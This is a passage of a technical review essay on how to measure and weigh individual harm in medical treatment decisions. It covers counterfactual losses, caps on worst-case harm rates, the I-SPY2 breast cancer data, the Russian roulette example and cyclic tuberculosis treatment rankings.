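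For some lasting conditions, a crossover trial comes closer to testing for individual harm, since each patient gets both treatments at different times. Dawid and Senn describe a study that gave volunteers two versions of a drug and then repeated the comparison, which let the researchers separate lasting differences between people from day-to-day variation. The researchers found no evidence that the relative absorption of the two versions differed from person to person. This design requires a patient's response to stay stable over time, and it is impossible when the outcome is death.

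### Objectives that a trial can evaluate

Some objectives refer to both potential outcomes and still don't require the joint distribution. When outcomes are yes or no, any score for an action that depends on both can be written as

α + β Y(1) + γ Y(0) + δ Y(1)Y(0).

A trial gives the averages of Y(1) and Y(0), but not the average of Y(1)Y(0), which is s, the share who recover either way. Except in degenerate cases, the average score is therefore identified only if δ is zero. The gain equality condition that Sarvet and Stensrud describe makes the δ term cancel when a doctor compares treating with not treating.

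In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) prove a general version of this result for losses, which are scores where lower is better. When treatment is as good as random among people with the same characteristics, the average loss is identified if and only if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve a single potential outcome. Individual harm, Y(0) − Y(1)Y(0), fails this test because the product Y(1)Y(0) involves both potential outcomes.

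With two options, a loss that passes the test always leads to the same choice as some ordinary loss that depends only on the outcome under the chosen action, but with three or more, the choices can differ. For example, a doctor might penalise an operation in proportion to how often a milder drug succeeds. The drug's success rate can then determine whether the doctor chooses the operation or no treatment, even if the doctor doesn't choose the drug. Evaluating this loss doesn't require knowing whether the drug would have cured the same patients as the operation, so a trial of all three options is enough.

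### Harm that runs through a side effect

A treatment can help a patient in one way and hurt the same patient in another. Yan and colleagues divide harm by whether it occurs through a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome. Their example is a cancer drug whose mediator is toxicity. Direct harm occurs if the drug would make a patient worse off even if toxicity stayed at the level it would have without the drug. Indirect harm occurs if the drug's effect on toxicity makes a treated patient worse off.

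These harms don't add up to total harm. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large groups, where 1 is a good outcome and 0 a bad one:

| | No drug | Drug, with toxicity as if untreated | Drug, with its actual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group two | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody does worse on the drug than without it, so total harm is zero. Yet half the patients (group one) suffer direct harm, and the other half (group two) suffer indirect harm. In group one, the drug's direct effect is bad, but its effect through toxicity makes up for it. In group two, the drug would have helped if it had not changed the patients' toxicity.

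A doctor deciding whether to prescribe this drug needs to know the total harm, which is zero here. Patients in group two lose nothing by taking the drug, although they miss a benefit that a version without the toxicity would have given them. The division is more useful to someone who can change the toxicity, for instance by adjusting the dose or adding a protective medicine. In this example, keeping toxicity at its untreated level would help group two and hurt group one.

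Direct and indirect harm are harder to measure than total harm. An ordinary trial shows the distribution of outcomes with and without the drug, but it has no arm in which patients take the drug and keep the toxicity they would have had without it. Yan and colleagues infer the missing distribution by assuming, among other things, that no unrecorded factor affects both toxicity and the outcome. Frailty could easily be such a factor, even in a randomised trial, because the trial randomises only the drug and not the toxicity. Even if the assumption holds, the two kinds of harm still depend on an unknown joint distribution, so the method gives only a range for each.

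## Rules that cap worst-case harm, and what they change

A trial doesn't measure the harm rate, but its data give an upper limit on it. Scauda and colleagues' decision rule maximises the expected outcome while keeping that limit below a set cap. The true harm rate is then below the cap too, however patients' outcomes with and without treatment are related. But doctors may have to withhold a treatment to prevent harm that would never have happened.

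### A budget for possible harm

Take a single treatment that nobody gets yet. Among people with characteristics x, let H(x) be the highest possible harm rate. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the recovery rate without treatment or the failure rate with it, whichever is smaller. Let d(x) again be the share who get the treatment. The task is to

maximise E[d(X) CATE(X)] subject to E[d(X) H(X)] ≤ B,

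where B is the cap. The condition averages the groups' separate upper limits because the joint distribution in one group doesn't restrict the joint distribution in another, so the worst can happen in every group at once.

The problem has the same form as the cap on average adverse events, with possible harm as the budget, and the same reasoning solves it. Each person treated uses up H(x) of the budget and adds CATE(x) to the expected number of recoveries. Doctors should therefore start with the groups that have the highest

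score(x) = CATE(x) / H(x)

and work down until the budget runs out, treating only part of the last group if necessary. Groups with a negative CATE stay untreated.

Scauda and colleagues extend this to several treatments and measure harm against whatever each patient gets now. In their example, two groups of patients are spread over three arms, as the treatment options in a trial are called. Arm 1 is best for group 1, with 65% success, and arm 2 is best for group 2, with 95%. The possible moves to the best arm are:

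| Patients who would move | Success now | Success after moving | CATE (points) | Highest harm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, arm 0 | 15% | 65% | 50 | 15% | 3.33 |
| Group 1, arm 2 | 20% | 65% | 45 | 20% | 2.25 |
| Group 2, arm 0 | 55% | 95% | 40 | 5% | 8 |
| Group 2, arm 1 | 65% | 95% | 30 | 5% | 6 |

Ranking by CATE puts both moves in group 1 first, while ranking by score puts both moves in group 2 first. This is because only 5% of group 2 fail on their best arm, and only those people can be harmed by moving to it.

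Suppose there are 100 patients in each combination of group and arm, 600 in all, and the cap allows at most 15 people to be worse off. If doctors move the patients with the largest CATE, they use the whole allowance on group 1, arm 0, and produce 50 more successes. If they follow the score instead, they can move all 200 patients in group 2 who aren't on their best arm and a third of the patients in group 1, arm 0, which produces about 87 more successes.

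The CATE rule would move all 400 patients, producing 165 more successes and leaving at most 45 people worse off. With a cap of 45 or more, the capped rule would do the same. The order matters only when the cap is low enough to stop some of the moves.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the score is a relative measure of benefit. It is one less than the larger of two ratios: the success rate after the move divided by the success rate before, or the failure rate before divided by the failure rate after. In group 1, arm 0, success becomes 4.33 times as common, so the score is 3.33. In group 2, arm 0, the failure rate falls from 45% to 5%, a ratio of 9, so the score is 8. Ranking groups by relative improvement, without considering individual harm, could give the same order.

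Assuming that a patient's outcomes under two arms are not negatively related lowers the upper limit on harm and changes the score. The four scores become 9.5, 6.4, 14.5 and 9.2, in the order of the table. Each equals the odds of success after the move divided by the odds before it, minus one, so the scores also measure relative benefit. Group 2, arm 0 still comes first, but group 1, arm 0 is now second.

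Either way, patients with a 15% success rate wait behind patients with a 55% success rate. Scauda and colleagues accept this because they want to protect the people a change would make worse off, and those aren't necessarily the people who are already worst off.

### Why patients move straight to the best arm

When outcomes are yes-or-no, a doctor who cautiously moves patients to a somewhat better treatment before trying the best one can put more of them at risk of harm. Moving group 2 from arm 0 to arm 1 would raise its success rate from 55% to 65%. But 35% of the group would fail on arm 1, and all of them could be people who would have succeeded on arm 0. Moving the group to arm 2 would raise its success rate by 40 points, to 95%, and could harm at most 5%.

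The same holds for any set of arms. The arm with the highest success rate offers the largest gain and has the fewest failures, so its upper limit on harm is no higher than any other arm's. Scauda and colleagues call moving directly to this arm "leapfrogging". A money budget is different because the best treatment may also be the most expensive.

Outcomes measured on a scale need a further condition. Scauda and colleagues give an example in which the present treatment produces an outcome of 2 for 30% of patients and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.6. A second treatment gives everyone 1. A third gives 60% of patients 2 and the rest 0, which is the best average, 1.2. If everyone moves to the second treatment, 30% of patients lose one unit each, an average loss of 0.3. If everyone moves to the third, the same 30% could lose two units each, an average loss of 0.6. Under a cap of 0.3 on average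 loss, everyone can move to the second treatment, which gives an average of 1, but only half can move to the third, which gives an overall average of 0.9.

To rule out such cases, they require the best treatment to be at least as good as the others at every rank of the outcome distribution. If outcomes are normally distributed and meet this condition, ranking by the score is the same as ranking by the gain measured in standard deviations, which is again a relative measure.

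When harm is measured against current practice, a cap limits the harm caused by changing treatment but not the harm caused by continuing it, which is a problem if current practice is bad. Suppose a hospital routinely gives a drug with which 60% of patients survive, although 65% would survive without it. Stopping the drug would raise survival by 5 points. But 35% of patients would die without the drug, and the survival rates are consistent with the drug saving all of them. Under a 5% cap, the hospital could therefore stop giving the drug to only one patient in seven.

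### Choosing a figure for the harm rate

Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, solve the capped problem for one treatment, with no treatment as the default. Their rule is to treat when the CATE exceeds β times the harm rate, where β rises as the cap tightens, so each cap corresponds to a weight on harm in the asymmetric utilities described earlier.

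They consider the upper limit too pessimistic for routine use. Harm reaches it only if nobody in a group would recover under both options or nobody would fail under both, which would be strange for most diseases. They offer three alternatives. An analyst can assume that a patient's two outcomes are unrelated given their recorded characteristics, which makes the harm rate q(x)(1 − p(x)). An expert can set a minimum for the correlation between the two outcomes, which lowers the limit. Or the analyst can keep the upper limit for most people but reduce it for the 5% or 10% with the highest limits.

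Wu and colleagues say this last option keeps harm under the cap with high probability. That claim is too strong, because the analyst reduces the limits for the people among whom harm could be most common. If harm is that common among them, the policy may exceed the cap.

An earlier method, which Li and co-authors presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023, also maximises the outcome under a cap on harm. It assumes that the two outcomes are not negatively related, and it keeps harm under the cap if this is true and the estimates are accurate.

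Wu and colleagues tested their capped rules on simulated samples of 1,000 people, with harm capped at 5%. The CATE rule harmed about 15% of people and led to success for 56%. The capped rules reduced harm to about 5%, with success for 52%. Half the people in the simulation succeed without any treatment, so the cap cut the gain from treatment from 6 points to 2, though Wu and colleagues call the 4-point loss minor. Because the CATE is benefit minus harm, losing 4 points of success while avoiding 10 points of harm means giving up about 14 points of benefit, which are successes that treatment would have brought about.

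They also applied the rules to the right heart catheterisation records described earlier. The CATE rule assigned the procedure to 75% of patients. With a cap of 5%, the rule based on the upper limit assigned it to about 38%, roughly the same share as the doctors had. Its estimated survival rate was higher than that of the doctors' choices. The cap therefore reversed the recommendation for more than a third of all patients. Estimated survival was highest under the CATE rule, but its advantage over two of the capped rules was not statistically significant.

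The 75% figure is suspect. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated from the same records that the procedure lowers 30-day survival by 4.5 percentage points on average. If it helps three quarters of patients, the other quarter must lose more than 18 points of survival on average. An error in the estimated CATE seems at least as likely, and a cap on harm is an indirect way of correcting it.

The harm in these records is also a calculated figure. Wu and colleagues report that the doctors' own decisions harmed between 5.5% and 7.9% of patients, depending on the assumed joint distribution. The patients and estimated survival rates were the same under each assumption.

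### A guarantee for the next patient

All these rules rely on estimated recovery rates, and if the estimates are wrong, harm can exceed the cap even in large samples. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) remove this weakness for randomised experiments with yes-or-no outcomes. Their method guarantees that the chance of treating and harming a new person from the same population as the participants is at most α, for any sample size and however poor the estimates.

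The method marks every participant whom the treatment might harm. These are the treated participants who failed, because they might have succeeded untreated, and the untreated participants who succeeded, because they might have failed with treatment. The marked group therefore includes everyone whom the treatment would harm, along with many whom it would not.

The analyst then uses a model fitted on other data to rank people by how promising they look for treatment. Suppose there are 199 participants to compare with and α is 10%. A new patient gets the treatment only if at most 19 marked participants rank at least as high. To see why this works, imagine listing all 200 people, with those whom the treatment would harm at the top, ordered from most to least promising. The new patient is equally likely to have any place on this list, so the chance of being in the first 20 places is 10%. A new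 patient who is treated and harmed must be in one of those places, because at most 19 marked participants, and therefore at most 19 whom the treatment would harm, can come before them. The chance that a new patient is treated and harmed is therefore at most 10% whichever model is used, although the model affects who gets treated.

Marking people on both arms would overstate the possible harm. Jin and Egami therefore use treated participants where failure with treatment is rarer than success without it, and untreated participants elsewhere. The share of marked people in each group then matches the upper limit on harm. If they also rank patients by the CATE divided by this limit, and the model becomes accurate as the data grow, the method approaches the best average outcome that any rule can achieve within the cap. Scauda and colleagues use the same score, which the two teams derived independently.

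The guarantee is weaker for medical records without randomisation. It holds only in large samples, and only if there is no unmeasured confounding and either the model of outcomes or the model of who got treated is accurate.

Jin and Egami simulated experiments with 500 to 2,000 people and a 10% cap on harm, linking each person's two outcomes so that harm was as common as the data allowed. Their method kept harm close to 10%, with an average outcome close to the best possible under the cap. The ICML method and a standard method that maximises the average outcome both went far over the cap. This was a hard test for the ICML method, because the simulation violated its assumption by design and two of the four settings also hid relevant characteristics. When the two outcomes are positively related, a method that uses this fact can treat more people within the same cap.

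The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound to a patient, because it limits harm as a share of everybody, including people who don't get the treatment. A policy with a 10% cap that treats 25 of every 100 people could harm 10 of those 25. Jin and Egami point out that a policy could satisfy the cap trivially by treating 10% of people at random, so a useful method also needs a good ranking.

### Treatment in stages

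Some treatments involve a decision every month. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the idea to reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of actions with the best total outcome. They use a penalty instead of a cap. At each stage, the utility of action a is

Y(a) − β × P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x),

where a′ is a reference action and the probability is the harm rate.

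They calculate the harm rate by assuming a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. The analyst has to supply the correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. If the outcomes follow bell curves, the harm rate is

Φ((r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / σ),

where r is the mean outcome, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the patient's two outcomes. A higher ρ makes σ smaller, so an action that is better on average then harms fewer people. After subtracting the penalty from each recorded outcome, the researchers use an ordinary algorithm to learn which action leads to the highest total.

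They prove that, with enough data, the learned policy comes close to the best policy for this penalised total in both outcome and harm. The proof assumes that few patients are near a tie between two actions, that there is no unmeasured confounding, and that the copula is correct. The resulting harm rate may be high or low, depending on β.

The medical test used 8,916 synthetic patients with HIV, each followed for 60 months, and four combinations of drugs. These are some of the results:

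| Assumed correlation ρ | Weight β | Average outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| 0 | 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| 0 | 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 5.70 | 13.0% |
| 1 | 7 | 5.07 | 7.7% |

With a weight of 7 and no correlation, the estimated harm rate fell by three quarters and the average outcome by 16%. Both policies did much better than the treatment in the original data, which had an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

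Li and colleagues describe the different values of ρ as a sensitivity check. By their formula, the unpenalised policy's harm rate should change with ρ, but they report 26.8% whether ρ is 0, 0.5 or 1. They seem to have varied ρ when learning the policies but not when measuring harm, so the table doesn't show how much the harm figures depend on ρ.

Their definition also counts harm separately at each stage, so a drug that makes a patient feel worse this month but much better for the rest of the year counts as harmful this month.

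### Breast cancer treatments in I-SPY2

I-SPY2 is an ongoing trial that compares several drug treatments, given before breast cancer surgery, against a shared control arm. Scauda and colleagues used data on 987 patients in 10 arms, divided into four subtypes by the receptors on their tumours. The outcome was a complete response, meaning pathologists found no remaining cancer after treatment. In each subtype, the researchers took the arm with the highest response rate as best and ranked the possible moves to it from the other arms, 24 in all.

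They compared the CATE order with the order under each score using the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely. The correlation was 0.83 for the score based on the assumption that outcomes are not negatively related, and 0.61 for the score that allows for any joint distribution. The first score therefore reverses the CATE order for about one pair of moves in twelve, and the second for about one in five.

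The raw response rates show how the ranking can reverse. Among patients with triple-negative cancer, 41% responded in the MK2206 arm and 66% in the pembrolizumab arm, a gain of 25 points. Among patients with hormone-positive, HER2-negative cancer, 12.5% responded in the ganetespib arm and 30% in the pembrolizumab arm, a gain of 17.5 points. Switching to pembrolizumab has the larger CATE in the first group, but it could harm up to 34% of those patients, compared with at most 12.5% in the second group. The scores are 0.72 for the first group and 1.4 for the second, so the second group's switch ranks first.

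The data include too few patients to support such distinctions, with only four in one combination of arm and subtype. When Scauda and colleagues simulated trials with the actual numbers of patients, each method identified only about half of its own true top three or top six moves. They then sorted the moves into broad tiers, counting one move as ahead of another if the probability that it ranked higher was above 70%, which is a low standard. Moving triple-negative patients out of the control arm was in the top tier under all three methods.

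They warn that the analysis only illustrates the scores and is not clinical advice. The arms a patient could enter, and the probability of entering each, depended on finer biological markers and on earlier results in the trial, so the raw response rates may not show what would happen if other patients moved to the same arm.

With that warning in mind, the same rates roughly show what a cap would do. Moving every patient to the best arm for their subtype would raise the response rate from 32% to 51%, though this gain is probably exaggerated because an arm can come out on top partly by luck. The harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. If the worst-case harm rate is capped at 5%, ranking moves by the score for any joint distribution allows a gain of 8.5 points, and ranking them by CATE allows 7.8. The two rankings differ by less than one point, while the cap removes more than half of the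 19-point gain.

### How much of the harm is real

In I-SPY2, all three methods pick the same best arm for each subtype, so the score affects only which patients move first and, if there is a cap, which patients don't move at all. In the catheterisation records, the capped rule changed the recommendation for over a third of patients. The difference comes mainly from the cap, which researchers chose for illustration, and from how much possible harm they allowed for. If the analyst assumes that outcomes are not negatively related, the highest harm rate in the I-SPY2 calculation falls from 21% to about 11%. A 15% cap would then block no moves, but it would block some under the more cautious assumption.

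None of the real datasets contains a count of people harmed. When every move is to an arm with a higher average, as in I-SPY2, the data are compatible with no harm. The reductions in harm were measured only in simulations, where the researchers generated both outcomes for every person and could compare them. Jin and Egami deliberately made harm as common as possible, which is a fair way to test a guarantee but does not show how often drugs harm people.

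A cap on worst-case harm is easiest to justify where the upper limit on harm is low, as in group 2, where moving to the best arm can harm at most 5% of patients. Where the limit is high, the cap blocks treatments that may harm nobody, and doctors can't find out afterwards whether the caution was worthwhile.

All four methods also use the same outcome to measure benefit and harm, which Scauda and colleagues list as a limitation of their own approach. In the I-SPY2 analysis, a patient whose cancer disappears but who has lasting side effects counts as unharmed. Li and colleagues present their HIV study as a trade-off between effectiveness and toxicity, but their harm rate counts only worse results on the outcome they are maximising. An analyst could put one cap on individual harm and another on average adverse events. With two caps, as Scauda and colleagues note, a single fixed score no longer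 solves the problem, because the penalty for each kind of harm depends on both caps.

Wu and colleagues motivate their method with Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In a trial with 1,690 patients, it lowered deaths within 28 days from 31% to about 25%, and another analysis linked it to a rise of 1.5 percentage points in serious bleeding. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011. Wu and colleagues attribute this to growing evidence of adverse effects, but according to the title of the regulator's notice they cite, the drug had failed to show a survival benefit. Bleeding is an omitted outcome that the trial could measure directly, and a missing survival benefit means that the estimated CATE was wrong. On the original trial results, up to 25% of all patients could have been killed by Xigris when they would otherwise have lived. A 5% cap on that share would therefore have restricted the drug to one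 patient in five, but this restriction would have been unrelated to the bleeding or the missing survival benefit.

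## Should individual harm count when average outcomes are equal?

In Mueller and Pearl's example, a drug raises survival from 21% to 49% in both sexes. It saves 28 of every 100 women and kills none, but it saves 49 of every 100 men and kills 21. Under the CATE rule, everyone gets the drug. Critics and defenders of the rule agree on treating the women but disagree about the men.

### Should men get the drug?

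Mueller and Pearl argue that equal averages don't settle the question, because the drug is safe for women and dangerous for men. Whether it is too dangerous for men depends on how many lives a doctor requires it to save for each death it causes. The drug saves 2.33 men for each man it kills.

Dawid and Senn object that refusing to treat would result in 28 more deaths in every hundred men. If the doctor knows only a patient's sex, he can spare the 21 men the drug would kill only by letting the 49 it would save die. A man who wants to live and knows only these figures would choose a 49% chance of survival over a 21% chance, and so would the men whom the drug will kill. Anyone who still refuses to treat must hold that the doctor's part in 21 deaths matters more than a choice that every patient would have made.

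In the example, the doctor can avoid the dilemma by asking men what they want. The drug kills only men inclined to decline it, so 70 in 100 survive if men choose for themselves, compared with 49 if all of them take it. But only 40 in 100 women survive if they choose freely, so their doctor should try to persuade the reluctant ones. The dilemma remains for a man who can't be asked, for instance because he is unconscious, and Scauda and colleagues consider it very difficult to resolve for an individual.

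They take a middle position based on the whole population. They argue that a policy that harms nobody is often unrealistic, but that women should get the drug before men if there isn't enough for everyone. With 100 women, 100 men and 100 doses, 70 people survive whether the doses go to the women or to the men, but giving them to the women avoids 21 deaths caused by the drug. A man could still object that a lottery would raise his chance of survival from 21% to 35% without reducing the total number of survivors.

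Putting women first also depends on the survey of patients' own choices. Based on the trial alone, the drug could kill up to 21% of either sex, and Scauda and colleagues' score would rank men and women equally. Their position is also less neutral when doses are plentiful, because their method still caps harm. If the cap is 5% of these 200 patients, doctors can treat all the women but only about 48 of the men, and about 15 more men die than if everyone got the drug.

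### The argument from medical ethics

Some readings of "first, do no harm" put the duty not to harm a patient above the duty to help. On this view, a doctor who gives the drug and kills 21 men does worse than one who withholds it and fails to save 49. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that medical ethics requires doctors to take due care under uncertainty, and that a doctor who prescribes what works best on average has done so.

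In *Russian roulette* (2024; published in *Biometrika* in 2025), Gelman and Mikhaeil give two other reasons for caution. One is that imposing a new treatment because it saves more lives overall can reduce people's control over their own lives. This is a good reason to ask for consent, but not to refuse the drug to a man who knows the risks and wants it, since refusal also takes the decision away from him.

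Their other reason is that a firm principle may be worth keeping even when it leads to some bad decisions, just as people value the rule of law although some verdicts are unjust. This reason could justify a simple prohibition that doctors and patients all understand. It gives less support to a harm penalty, which permits killing at a set exchange rate and cannot be applied without a statistical model.

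None of these replies is an argument against avoiding harm when average outcomes are equal. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour their treatment 1, which never kills, over treatment 2, which has the same 80% survival rate. A defender of the CATE rule can agree with those doctors, because their choice does not reduce the number of recoveries.

### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil sympathise with the wish to avoid harm, but they think the usual way of expressing it can give absurd advice. Their example is a player who must fire a six-chamber revolver with one bullet in it, or swap it for a seven-chamber revolver that also has one bullet. The player spins the cylinder before firing, and the two results are independent. Out of 42 players, on average:

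| Result with each gun | Players |
|---|---|
| Survive with either gun | 30 |
| Survive only with the seven-chamber gun | 6 |
| Survive only with the six-chamber gun | 5 |
| Die with either gun | 1 |

Swapping reduces the deaths from seven to six, so every player should want to swap. But suppose that a death caused by swapping counts twice as much as a life saved by it. Gelman and Mikhaeil score a life saved as 0.5 and a death caused as −1, so the average score for swapping is

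0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

and the player should keep the more dangerous gun. In the harm-penalised utility, any weight λ above 0.2 gives the same advice.

Their remedy is to treat each potential outcome as random for the individual player, and to replace "lives" or "dies" with the player's chance of survival before comparing the options. Swapping raises everybody's chance from 5/6 to 6/7, so it harms nobody, and its score is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) notes that they take the two results to be independent whether the probabilities reflect ignorance or real chance. The table of players is therefore the same in both cases.

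Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the original calculation for cases in which the outcome depends on a lasting trait of the person. For example, one antidote to a deadly snakebite fails in the one-sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The failure rates match the odds for the two guns, but with the new antidote, particular people would die whom the old one would have saved. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that a cautious doctor might stay with the old one.

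That distinction is hard to apply to a patient who doesn't know their genes, because they face the same chances as the roulette player and have the same reason to switch. Gelman and Mikhaeil come close to admitting this with an example of a company that will lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by six if it does nothing, and every customer whose number is divisible by seven if it acts. Each customer's outcome is fixed in advance, yet they say it could make sense to treat it as random, because the numbers are unrelated to anything relevant about the people. How to model the outcomes then depends on why someone wanted to avoid harm.

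### Is the odd advice incoherent?

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the advice is unsuitable for roulette but may be sensible elsewhere. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant before trial or set cash bail, which may mean detention. Five sixths of released defendants avoid rearrest, compared with six sevenths of those given bail. If a defendant's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 6 of 42 cases and causes a rearrest in 5 of 42. A judge who gives more weight to harm the state causes than to harm it prevents could reasonably choose release.

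The example is less favourable to them than it looks. Detention burdens every defendant who is detained, including those who would have avoided rearrest anyway. An ordinary utility that counts setting bail as worse than 1/42 of a rearrest also favours release, and applying it doesn't require knowing what would have happened to the same person under the other decision. Koch and colleagues themselves point out that an ordinary utility with a large enough penalty would favour the six-chamber gun.

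Their criticism of the remedy is more damaging. When Y(0) and Y(1) can only be 0 or 1, an analyst can define a player's score for swapping in two ways that always agree. One is a comparison: the score is 0.5 if Y(1) is higher, −1 if Y(0) is higher and 0 if they are equal. The other is a formula, which simplifies to

0.5 Y(1) − Y(0) + 0.5 Y(0)Y(1).

With the survival chances 5/6 and 6/7 as inputs, the comparison gives 0.5 and the formula gives −1/21. The instruction "use probabilities instead of outcomes" is therefore incomplete, because it can favour either gun depending on how the analyst wrote the utility. The version that favours the safer gun picks whichever of two options has the higher chance of survival, as the CATE rule does, so the extra weight on harm no longer affects the choice.

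Gelman and Mikhaeil also claim that utilities like theirs break the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. These axioms are conditions on a person's preferences. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. A person whose preferences meet all the axioms acts as if maximising an expected utility. Koch and colleagues prove that harm-averse preferences can meet them if a consequence includes what would have happened under the other options. Surviving when the other gun would have killed the player is then a different consequence from surviving when neither gun would have.

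The proof applies the standard theorem to a longer list of consequences and shows that a harm-averse person can be consistent, contrary to the charge of incoherence. It can't establish that keeping the six-chamber gun is wise, because the axioms allow almost any consistent set of values.

### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud make a different charge of inconsistency, which arises when there are several treatments and more than two outcomes. Their hypothetical patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet made them ill. The table lists six outcomes from worst to best and shows how often each follows from each treatment:

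| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5. Cure with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6. Cure without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |

One trial compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. The antibiotics harm patients who would get outcome 2 with them and outcome 4 without them. Half the patients get outcome 2 with antibiotics, but up to a sixth of all patients could be people who get outcome 2 with antibiotics and would die without them. The antibiotics therefore harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients and help the other 1/2 to 2/3. A doctor who switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms will adopt the antibiotics.

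A later trial compares weak antibiotics with strong ones, which are now the standard treatment. The same limits apply, so the weak antibiotics help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest. The doctor switches again.

But weak antibiotics do worse than no treatment for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, so by the same rule the doctor should now stop treating, which was the starting point. If each patient's outcomes under the three options are independent, strong antibiotics beat no treatment for 58% of patients, weak antibiotics beat strong ones for 58%, and no treatment beats weak antibiotics for 69%.

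The rule goes wrong because it counts people regardless of how much they gain or lose, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. Sawant and Stensrud based the example on dice that beat one another in a circle, and say they chose the numbers to show the problem as cleanly as possible. The example doesn't show how often real treatments would behave like this.

### What expected utility does with the same outcomes

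Maximising expected utility avoids the circle by giving each treatment one number. The order of the treatments then depends on how much better each outcome is than the one below it. Sawant and Stensrud score the outcomes on three scales, all of which respect the ranking from death to full cure:

| Scores for outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
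| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.17 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.67 | 5.00 | 5.83 |

On a scale with equal steps between outcomes, the three treatments tie. If the scale puts a cure far above any form of tuberculosis, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. If it instead puts latent tuberculosis close to a cure, and infection that resists strong antibiotics close to death, the order reverses. Sawant and Stensrud state that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments.

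A supporter of harm-averse rules could say that this makes expected utility just as arbitrary. But a patient can say how bad latent tuberculosis would be compared with a resistant infection, and the trials supply everything else that expected utility requires. Harm-averse rules require the same judgements to distinguish large harms from small ones, and they also require knowing which outcomes belong to the same patient.

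### How far the objection reaches

The circle arises only when both the rule ignores the size of a harm and the default changes after each trial.

If no treatment stays the default throughout, even a simple count of people helped minus people harmed gives each option a single score. With independent outcomes, strong antibiotics help 58% of patients and harm 42%, a net score of 17 points. Weak antibiotics help 31% and harm 69%, a net score of −39. No treatment scores zero by definition. Strong antibiotics therefore rank first, and the ranking cannot be circular because each option has one fixed score.

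The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues also takes size into account. Even if the default can move, the doctor accepts a switch only if it raises expected utility by more than the harm penalty, which is never negative. The doctor may therefore refuse some switches that would raise expected utility, but every switch the doctor accepts raises it, so the doctor can't return to an earlier treatment. This answers a warning from Gelman and Mikhaeil that such rules may be open to a "money pump", a series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that leaves them poorer.

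Koch and colleagues deal with the circle by scoring all three treatments together. One such score counts the rival treatments that an option beats in the same patient. With independent outcomes, the averages are 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak ones, so there is a clear winner. Unlike with an ordinary utility, the order of two treatments may then depend on how well a third one works, even if the doctor can't choose the third, a drawback that Koch and colleagues acknowledge.

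So Sawant and Stensrud have a sound argument against ranking treatments by pairwise counts of people harmed. It doesn't reach the harm-penalised utility, whose weakness in this example is that it favours whatever doctors already do. The table uses the equal-step scale, independent outcomes and a weight λ of 1:

| Default | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 3.50 | 2.67 | 2.81 |
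| Strong antibiotics | 2.67 | 3.50 | 2.67 |
| Weak antibiotics | 2.81 | 2.67 | 3.50 |

All three treatments have the same expected utility, so the default is always chosen. The roulette player is in the same position and, at this weight, keeps whichever gun is the default, whether it has six chambers or seven.

### Choosing the default

Richens and colleagues regard the freedom to choose a default as an advantage, because everyday statements about harm usually imply one. They illustrate this with variations on their two treatments. The amounts below follow from the cure and survival rates they assume, with death scored as a loss of 1:

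| What happened before the patient died | Implied default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor gave treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor gave nothing, although guidelines required treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A doctor followed guidelines and gave treatment 2, which caused an allergic reaction | No treatment | 0.5 |
| A bystander with no duty of care gave nothing | No treatment | 0 |

The negligent doctor and the bystander both did nothing for the same kind of patient, but only the doctor caused harm, because only the doctor had a duty to treat. Choosing the default used to calculate harm therefore requires a moral judgement about duties, and Richens and colleagues offer no general method for making it.

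The default against which harm is measured can change which treatment a harm-averse doctor prefers. Suppose treatment 2 is a hospital's standard of care. If harm is measured against current practice, as Scauda and colleagues propose, treatment 2 causes none. Switching to treatment 1 would save the ten patients in a hundred whom treatment 2 kills and who would have lived untreated. But both treatments have 80% survival, so at least ten other patients must survive only on treatment 2, and the switch would harm them. A harm-averse doctor using this default would therefore keep treatment 2, even though the deaths it causes were the original reason for counting harm.

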